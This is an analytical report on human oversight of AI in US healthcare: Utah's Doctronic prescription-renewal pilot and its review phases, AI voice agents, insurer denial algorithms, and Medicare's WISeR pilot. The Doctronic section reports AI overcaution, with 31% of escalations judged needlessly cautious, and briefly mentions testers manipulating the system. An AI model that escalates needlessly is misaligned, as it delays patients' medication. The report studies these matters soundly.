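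Clinicians underestimate this conditional support. In *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, Yesil (2026) reports that only 36% of primary-care clinicians think their patients are comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 percentage points below the patients' own figure. Yesil also reports that 89% of providers had used AI in the past year but only 20% had received formal training in it, so patients are trusting reviewers who mostly lack such training.

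Few polls ask specifically about messages. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells information products to clinicians, 63% of patients approved of clinicians using AI to answer their emails, though they may still want to be told when this happens. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) found in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 80% of adults want their provider to tell them if AI explains their lab results. AB 3030 does not require this disclosure once a clinician has reviewed the explanation. Of the same adults, 46% did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

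Poll respondents presumably picture a doctor who reads carefully and corrects mistakes, so the polls measure how much people want that kind of oversight. The simulation suggests that patients often won't get it from someone working through an inbox.

### Replies and calls that nobody checks first

As described earlier, certain inbox tools can already send replies without human review in some configurations. On the telephone, prior review is impossible because a caller won't wait while a nurse approves each sentence. During a call, a hospital can have at most a human on the loop.

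MUSC Health, in South Carolina, uses a SoundHound AI voice agent named Emily. In July 2026 it extended Emily to its retail and specialty pharmacies, with a direct connection to its Epic records (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent "Emily" to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*).

Epic is preparing for AI agents that do more than draft replies. In October it launched Connectors, which lets its own AI tools and hospital-built agents carry out tasks in other companies' software (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It is also exploring agents for routine visits, partly to reduce delays for appointments, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026). An agent that conducts a visit would have to judge symptoms during the conversation, and a clinician would have much less chance to correct it than with a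 portal message.

Monitoring every call live would take about as much staff time as answering the calls. Hospitals therefore have to rely on the AI to transfer difficult calls, on automatic alerts, and on staff who read transcripts afterwards.

Operational staff can monitor whether the service works, but a nurse or pharmacist has to monitor what callers reveal about their health. A call-centre supervisor can see that a caller was stuck in a loop or hung up angry. But if a man asks when his inhaler will be ready and mentions that he now uses it every hour, the supervisor may see a successful call about a refill, while a nurse would recognise that his asthma is out of control.

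Those clinicians need to read transcripts of calls that the AI did not transfer, because its most dangerous mistake is failing to transfer an urgent call. A random sample would include few of these missed calls, but a second model that flags urgent language, like those Mass General Brigham tested on written messages, could list the most likely ones first. The clinicians would also have to read these transcripts within hours, because a patient who has described an emergency to the AI may believe that the clinic knows about it.

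## AI prescribing in Utah and its staged physician review

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The pilot of Doctronic's system has three phases, and physicians check less of the system's work in each successive phase. The pilot was still in the first phase in August, and far too few cases have been reviewed to rule out rare but serious errors.

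### How Utah set its rules aside

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can offer a company "regulatory mitigation", meaning the state agrees not to enforce particular rules against the company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the field must also agree. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which signed the Doctronic agreement along with the office in October 2025.

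Utah can waive only its own rules. It is unclear whether Doctronic also needs permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration, and its executives would not say whether they had sought it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The agreement's original term was 12 months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may grant up to two 12-month extensions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open on 19 November, after the original term had ended, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

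### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
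3. The system checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or overdue blood tests. It also checks her other medicines for interactions.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician.

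The patient pays $4 and can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 medicines, but the state has since removed two, butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeat). Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

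Many of the remaining 190 are low-risk, such as antihistamines and vitamins. Others can do serious harm if a patient's condition has changed. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, several diabetes drugs, and the steroid prednisone.

### Three phases, and one amendment

Published descriptions of the review phases conflict, mainly because the state changed the agreement after signing it.

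| Phase | Signed agreement | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| One | Physicians review every renewal before it goes out, for the first 250 patients | The same review, for the first 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group |
| Two | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | The same review, for the next 1,000 requests in each group, according to Nonalgorithmic |
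| Three | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | No published change |

The limit was originally 250 patients and is now 250 patients per medication group. The office must also approve the move from phase one to phase two.

The sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case, and the state's list of amendments includes no change to this. The 10% figure probably belongs to phase three. Nonalgorithmic describes phase three as involving a clinician only when the system's own rules call for one, but the agreement still requires the monthly sample.

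On Liu and Liu's scale, phase one is level A2 (human-confirmed execution), and phases two and three are A3 (bounded delegated action).

Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The amendment makes that move much slower. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, from heart medicines to eye drops. If these are the "medication groups", then at 250 prescriptions per group, 2,250 must go through phase one before all the drugs have left it. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals between January and September, so at most two groups could have reached 250.

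At that pace, 2,250 renewals would take until about October 2028, when the last possible extension ends. Even this estimate assumes that patients request drugs from each group equally often. Glaucoma drops will take much longer than blood-pressure tablets unless the service grows a lot.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. When they did not, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations. Reviewers judged 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

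| What happened | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 65.5 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4.3 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2.2 |
| AI escalated, appropriately | 19.3 |
| AI escalated, too cautiously | 8.7 |

(The last two rows assume that all the escalations were clinical.)

The 97% figure is lenient because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had declined to approve. The second review could therefore raise the figure but not lower it. If two physicians had reviewed every case and each had independently declined 9%, both would have approved only about 83%. The 91% figure is a better guide to how often one physician accepts the AI's recommendation.

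Doctronic's reviewers asked for more information in one case out of eleven, which suggests that they were not simply approving everything. In the message simulation described earlier, by contrast, most physicians let each faulty draft through. But Doctronic's cases contained no planted errors, so the results can't show how many mistakes its reviewers missed.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if they agree with its product. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but two physicians and an AI can agree and still be wrong if they all lack the result of a recent kidney test.

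Fierce Healthcare reports the percentages without the number of cases behind them, but later figures give an upper limit. Nonalgorithmic cites data, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and published by the radio station KUER in October, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. That is about a quarter, far below 72%. One explanation is that most requests never reached a decision, perhaps because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up during the identity check. If 600 completed renewals were 72% of the decisions, only about 830 requests reached a decision.

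Of the fewer than 600 renewals reviewed, 13 (more than 2%) raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. That is in line with the 3% (2.2 in 72) from the first five months.

Doctronic has said publicly that it has had no adverse events. This is consistent with the 13 flagged cases, because in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The absence of harm is therefore evidence about the AI and the physicians together, and much weaker evidence of how patients would have fared with the AI alone, which the state has to judge before phase two.

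The state's independent review, which uses ten volunteer clinicians, was still under way in November. Until it is finished, nearly all the evidence on the AI's accuracy comes from the company.

There is even less evidence of benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, acknowledges that the office had only anecdotes, such as praise for round-the-clock service in several languages. The office planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. The page also reports that outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to manipulate the system, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

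### Tuning the system

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have found some of its escalations too cautious. A patient whose renewal is escalated unnecessarily may run out of tablets while waiting for a physician.

But the AI can't drop the 8.7 unnecessary escalations and keep the 19.3 appropriate ones, since it would not have escalated both if it could tell them apart. Suppose looser settings stopped eight of the unnecessary escalations and, by mistake, one of the appropriate ones. The AI would then handle 81% of requests alone, up from 72%, while unsound recommendations would rise from 2.2 to 3.2 per 100 requests, an increase of almost half. Physicians would catch many of these in phase one, but in phase three they would read at most a tenth.

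Tuning also weakens the earlier evidence, because physicians reviewed decisions the AI made under its old settings. Under the agreement, patients count toward each phase, and the count does not restart when the company changes the system. A drug group could therefore reach phase two after 250 renewals, most of them made by a version that Doctronic no longer uses. It would be safer to restart the count for the affected drugs after any change that makes the AI less cautious.

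### How much 250 cases can prove

Even if the AI made no serious errors in 250 renewals, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of its renewals, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 1.2% figure is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5% when *n* is 250. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation.

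| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

At 1.2%, the AI would make 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but phase one alone can't establish that. If the AI made no serious errors in all 1,250 cases by the end of phase two, the limit would fall to 0.24%.

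The first row of the table shows why the amendment matters. Suppose blood thinners make up 2% of renewals. Under the original rule, only about five of the first 250 cases would have involved them, and five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. The AI could have been allowed to act independently based mainly on its record with blood-pressure tablets and antacids, then renewed drugs that can cause a fatal bleed. Counting each class separately prevents this for blood thinners, which have their own class in the agreement. It works less well for steroids, because the agreement puts prednisone in the same class as ibuprofen and hay-fever tablets.

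The extra review takes little physician time. At the two minutes a case assumed earlier, one physician could review 1,250 renewals in about seven working days. Reviewing 1,250 renewals in each of the nine groups would take about 63 working days, or a little over three months. Where an error could cause a patient to bleed to death, the state could reasonably ask for several times as many cases.

In phase three, errors become hard to find. If the AI makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals and physicians review a random 10%, only one renewal in 10,000 will be both wrong and reviewed. Reviewers would therefore encounter their first error after 10,000 renewals on average. By then the AI would have made about ten errors, nine of them in renewals that nobody reviewed. It would take about 30,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error. With a 5% sample, the lowest the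 agreement allows, these figures rise to 20,000 and about 60,000 renewals.

These figures also assume that a reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she catches only one in three, as the physicians in the message simulation did, the average wait rises to 30,000 renewals. At the pilot's present volume of about 800 a year, even 10,000 renewals would take more than 12 years. A service with many more patients would reach that number sooner, but more patients would be exposed to errors in the meantime.

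Doctronic could improve the odds by sampling riskier drugs more heavily. If blood thinners are 2% of renewals, physicians could review every one and still have most of a 10% sample left for other drugs. The agreement calls for "structured" sampling, which seems to allow this.

Sampling is one of several ways to find errors. Pharmacists can question a renewal, patients can complain, and a second AI reviews every conversation. Each of these checks has limits. For example, a pharmacist may not have the patient's blood results either, and a patient who has a stroke may never connect it with a renewal two months earlier.

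### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physicians' conduct, learned of the pilot from the news. According to Perrone, five AI specialists oversee the program, none of them doctors. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, because the AI would authorise renewals without the clinical oversight they thought necessary. They considered the board best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care, according to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

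The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot already met the standard of care because practising medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. They pointed out that the board's role is advisory, objected in a footnote that members had acted outside a public meeting, and invited the board to examine the pilot's data.

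That reply defends phase one well but does much less to address the board's main worry, renewals that no physician reads beforehand. The state could have kept the service running and eased that worry by promising to stay in phase one until the board had seen independent results. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and its requirement of 250 cases per drug group delays phase two in practice.

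The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that patients he sees after six months often have a changed medical history. A physician who knows the patient can check the latest blood tests before renewing a prescription. Doctronic's AI relies mainly on the patient's own answers and a record of past prescriptions. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues noted that public documents do not show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The human reviewers had the same gap because they judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered.

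The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) addresses this objection. The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, with a free video visit as the alternative. It rejected this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and many of them might lose the service. Instead it recommended that Doctronic ask for the record or offer a visit, and note the reason if the patient declines both.

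The office's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. But the emergency refill covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, while Doctronic can renew for up to 90 days and more than once. According to the memorandum itself, an up-to-date record matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's whole purpose.

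The office's argument that a full record would add little is also weak. It reasoned that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use. Metformin is also on the list, and the memorandum gives a kidney test as an example of what a record adds for patients taking it.

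The office accepted some of the boards' clinical concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, which has since happened, and tightening the rules for several other drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. These patients would also need current blood results on file and a physician visit at about day 90. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These rules address the right problem because they make the AI stop when information is missing, as well as when a patient reports something wrong.

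### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Patients who are harmed keep all their legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the office or the licensing division that arise from the pilot. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure itself. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic calls its policy the first of its kind. It also cites Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, who says courts have not yet worked out who is liable for the AI's errors.

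The May memorandum found, however, that Doctronic's own terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship, disclaimed liability for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would have to renew more than 50 times in six months for the fees to exceed $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office's FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But in August, Jaiswal and colleagues still reported terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Courts might refuse to enforce such terms, but a patient would first have to find a lawyer willing to challenge them.

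Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but in the agreement the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. This weakens the state's guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each prescription. In phase three, most prescriptions would name a physician who had never read the case. A patient could still sue, but a complaint against that physician's licence would probably fail.

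The promised protection covers only physicians who do not deal directly with the patient or another health-care provider. As worded, it could exclude a physician who takes a pharmacist's call about a renewal. The state could fix this by protecting any physician who follows the review procedure, regardless of whom they speak to.

The agreement also exempts Doctronic from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The company must log every decision the AI makes, but a patient who wanted to prove that she had told the AI about her kidney disease might have trouble getting those logs.

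### Acne cream and the other pilots

Utah has authorised several more pilots in 2026. Nolla Health's, which began in October, is the most ambitious because its AI diagnoses patients and starts new treatment. The AI may treat only mild to moderate acne in adults, and may prescribe creams and gels but not tablets. It must refuse or escalate anyone who is pregnant, is breastfeeding or has severe acne.

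Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric drugs. Its review plan, as the Utah Department of Commerce describes it, resembles Doctronic's but sets pass marks.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews some psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses acne, prescribes creams and gels |
| Review before release | First 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
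| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Most of the Nolla column comes from Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The 95% comes from the state's FAQ, which describes a stricter plan. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription, and the AI must complete hundreds of cases without missing any of its mandatory exclusions before it can advance. Later audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of cases.

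Nolla's 100 patients are a small sample for deciding to release an AI that makes diagnoses. Even if the AI made no serious errors in those cases, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%. The state can justify the release because the wrong acne cream does little harm. A reviewer who reads the case a week later can usually stop the treatment before it causes anything worse than sore skin. Review after the fact is much less useful for a blood thinner. At Nolla, the risk of harm is greater when a patient is pregnant, and the AI probably depends on the patient to tell it so.

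Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first reviewer falls short of both Nolla's and Legion's thresholds, while its 97% agreement after a second opinion would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. A threshold therefore means little unless the terms also specify whose opinion counts. The FAQ's version of the Nolla plan does this best because it requires both physicians to approve, so a second opinion can only make the test harder to pass.

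Nolla's plan also requires the company to tell the state within 24 hours of a severe adverse event and return to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement lets the state modify or end the pilot at any time, but it doesn't make a return to full review automatic after such an event.

August AI has permission to renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness has permission to assess patients and guide them through physical-therapy exercises, which *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes as postpartum care. The state plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals, which would correct a weakness of the Doctronic pilot, which launched with no plans for an independent evaluation. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarises a commentary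 in which Mello, who is now on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, complained about this.

The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. If all 40 went ahead with 1,250 reviewed cases each, independently checking every case would take 50,000 reviews. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 280 working days, or a little more than one full-time reviewer for a year. Even at ten minutes each, they would take between six and seven full-time reviewers for a year. Utah could afford to pay these reviewers instead of relying on volunteers.

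## Insurers' algorithms and the doctors who sign denials

In Utah, physicians mainly guard against an AI that approves too much, but at health insurers, denials are the greater risk to patients. Many US states allow only a clinician to deny coverage for treatment as medically unnecessary. But a clinician can sign a denial without opening the patient's file, and doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly did so hundreds of thousands of times in 2022.

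### How an insurer decides whether to pay

An insurer can decide before treatment, during a long stay in a nursing home, or after the bill arrives. Insurers call approval in advance **prior authorization**. The steps are broadly the same each time:

1. The doctor's office sends a request or a bill, with codes for the diagnosis and the treatment and sometimes the patient's records.
2. Software checks that the patient is insured and compares the codes or records with the insurer's criteria.
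3. If everything matches, the insurer often approves without involving a person.
4. A nurse usually looks at the rest and can approve them.
5. A physician employed by the insurer, the medical director, decides the remaining cases and signs any denial on medical grounds.
6. The patient or the doctor can appeal.

Insurers can refuse some requests without a doctor's review, for example when the form lacks an insurance number. The doctor's role is to judge medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment.

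Insurers denied 12% to 18% of standard prior-authorization requests in 2025, according to an analysis by the health-policy organisation KFF, reported in 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026). In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could get patients treated sooner by speeding up these reviews, but they also point to reports of inappropriate denials. Undark (2026) reports that federal deadlines for prior authorization have applied to most publicly funded plans since January. Deadlines shorten patients' waits but also pressure reviewers to work faster.

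### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx system handled claims for care that patients had already received. It approved a claim if Cigna's list paired the diagnosis code with the code for the test or procedure. Otherwise the claim could go into a batch for a medical director to deny. The system was much simpler than modern AI, but the doctor was in the same position as someone approving an AI's output.

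ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna physician told ProPublica, as quoted by Becker's in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. The physician said 50 claims took ten seconds.

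Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One doctor has about 220 hours in two months, based on the working hours assumed earlier for reviewers.

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.5 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 91 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 114 |

In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes as the time for a prior authorization, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in that time.

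Cigna replied that PxDx lets it pay claims quickly and leaves medical directors more time for complex reviews. It also said a denial should cost patients nothing extra if they use in-network providers, which have contracts with Cigna. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, told PBS that the system does approve matching claims automatically, but that their story was about the denials. Cigna's point about cost omits that the doctor or laboratory presumably goes unpaid if an in-network patient owes nothing, and that a patient outside the network may get the bill.

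A better defence is that many of the denials may have been correct. If a plan covers a blood test only for certain conditions, a doctor could read the file for five minutes and reach the same answer as the list. But Cigna labelled these claims "not medically necessary", which is a judgment about the patient. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the records and use their expertise before making that judgment. The records might show a second condition that justified the test, which the doctor's office had left off the bill.

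### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Reviewers face constraints besides time. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, faces a lawsuit over a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, including the number of days in a rehabilitation facility. UnitedHealth acquired it in 2020 when it bought naviHealth for over $1 billion.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the federal government pays to cover people on Medicare. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements, and that the algorithm overrode physicians' decisions.

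The allegation about staff comes largely from an investigation by the health news site STAT. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises STAT's claim that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, which is less than five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. Employees could hardly ever depart from the prediction if the goal applied to each patient, and would have to offset longer stays with shorter ones if it applied to an average.

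UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Both this and the allegation about targets could be true. If managers judge employees on how closely their decisions match a prediction, the prediction largely determines the result, even if a person makes every decision. Evidence of how UnitedHealth treated employees who missed the target would therefore be more informative than a description of the software.

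The court has ruled only on which claims can continue and what evidence UnitedHealth must produce:

- On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let some of the claims proceed, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records.
- In September 2025, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused UnitedHealth's request to split the exchange of evidence into stages.
- On 9 March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents. It granted the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

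The case was still far from trial in the autumn. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until mid-September to disclose any expert evidence for bringing the case as a class action on behalf of patients. In August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). These rulings do not establish that UnitedHealth held its staff to the predictions or wrongly denied anyone care.

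### What the law asks of the clinician

California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, is the best-known law on AI in these decisions. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains that only a licensed physician or health-care professional may decide medical necessity under the law. According to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, it covers reviews before, during and after care, and also requires disclosure and audits.

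The signature requirement predates SB 1120. According to the bill text in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), existing law referred to a licensed professional "competent to evaluate specific clinical issues" approving or denying requests. SB 1120 made clear that software cannot take that person's place and added requirements on what the reviewer considers.

Texas, Maryland, Nebraska and Arizona passed their own laws in 2025. All five laws keep a person responsible for the denial, but they differ in how much they regulate the review behind it.

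| Law | In force | Information | Independence | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Reviewer must consider the patient's history and circumstances | AI may not replace the clinician's decision | None |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | No specific rule for the reviewer | Automated systems may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | None |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | AI must use the patient's own history, not only group data | AI may not replace the clinician's role | None |
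| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | No specific rule for the reviewer | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | None |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | Medical director must review each denial individually | Director must use independent judgment and not rely solely on others' recommendations | None |

Nebraska's rule comes closest to requiring only a doctor's signature. An insurer could apparently comply by having a doctor glance at the AI's recommendation and agree. Arizona requires more, but the word "solely" in its rule leaves a similar gap, since a director might read one page of the record and then follow the recommendation. Texas has the strictest wording. If an AI marks a request as failing the criteria and a doctor signs the denial mainly for that reason, the AI has arguably made part of the decision.

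California's rule on information also indirectly limits how quickly a doctor can review a case. Nobody can consider a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a system run like PxDx would probably break the law. But a regulator would need the insurer's time records to prove it, and a 30-second review would be harder to challenge. None of the laws prevents an insurer from setting productivity targets that leave too little time for a proper review.

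Federal law also largely keeps state laws from applying to Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the UnitedHealth case, and to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves.

### Medicare pays companies to refuse

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, almost never required prior authorization until January 2026. It then began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states, covering services such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, encourages the companies that review requests to use AI. The companies are Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas, Zyter in Arizona and Virtix Health in Washington.

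A doctor can either ask for approval before treating the patient or treat first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. CMS wants as many approvals as possible to be automatic. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.

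CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) says the company should normally answer within three days, but it sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. It specifies the documents needed to justify a service, so it regulates what information the reviewer gets more than Nebraska's law does. The clinician is less independent, however, because they work for a company that earns money when a refusal stands.

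CMS calculates the payment for each such refusal like this:

payment = average Medicare cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount allows for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. The quality multiplier is 100% for companies with good scores and 90% for those with the worst. Suppose a service costs Medicare $1,000 on average and the discount is 10% (both figures are invented). A company with good scores then earns $225 for a denial, and one with the worst scores earns $202.50. Companies earn nothing for an approval. They also lose the payment for a denial if the doctor resubmits successfully within 120 days or someone wins an appeal.

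CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that its payment rules discourage bad refusals, because a company gets only one payment per patient for a service and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. Payment by savings gives companies a reason to look hard for waste, whereas a fixed fee per review would mainly reward speed. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center think the pilot could save Medicare money.

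A wrong refusal earns the company as much as a right one if nobody contests it. Suppose each clinical review costs the company $30 and an automatic approval costs nothing. A wrong refusal then costs $30 to issue. If the doctor contests it successfully, the company spends another $30 and loses the $225. The company gains on average unless doctors overturn more than about three-quarters of its wrong refusals. A quality penalty of at most 10% is a weak deterrent against those gains, so the safeguard depends mainly on CMS finding bad refusals in its audits and being willing to expel a company.

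Medicare pays its regular regional contractors differently, reimbursing them for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Hanson also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

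### The first results from WISeR

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients early in the program. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

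Two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS chose services it considers prone to waste, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that reviews were careless. But CMS also wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". At ten minutes each, properly reviewing 20,000 refusals would occupy only about ten clinicians for three months.

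Letters released in October show that CMS confronted three other companies. Genzeon, which had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, accepted full responsibility. Zyter had sent no decision letters but said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures they once completed in about two weeks. Hospitals have an interest in opposing the pilot, but long waits in its first months would be consistent with CMS's letters.

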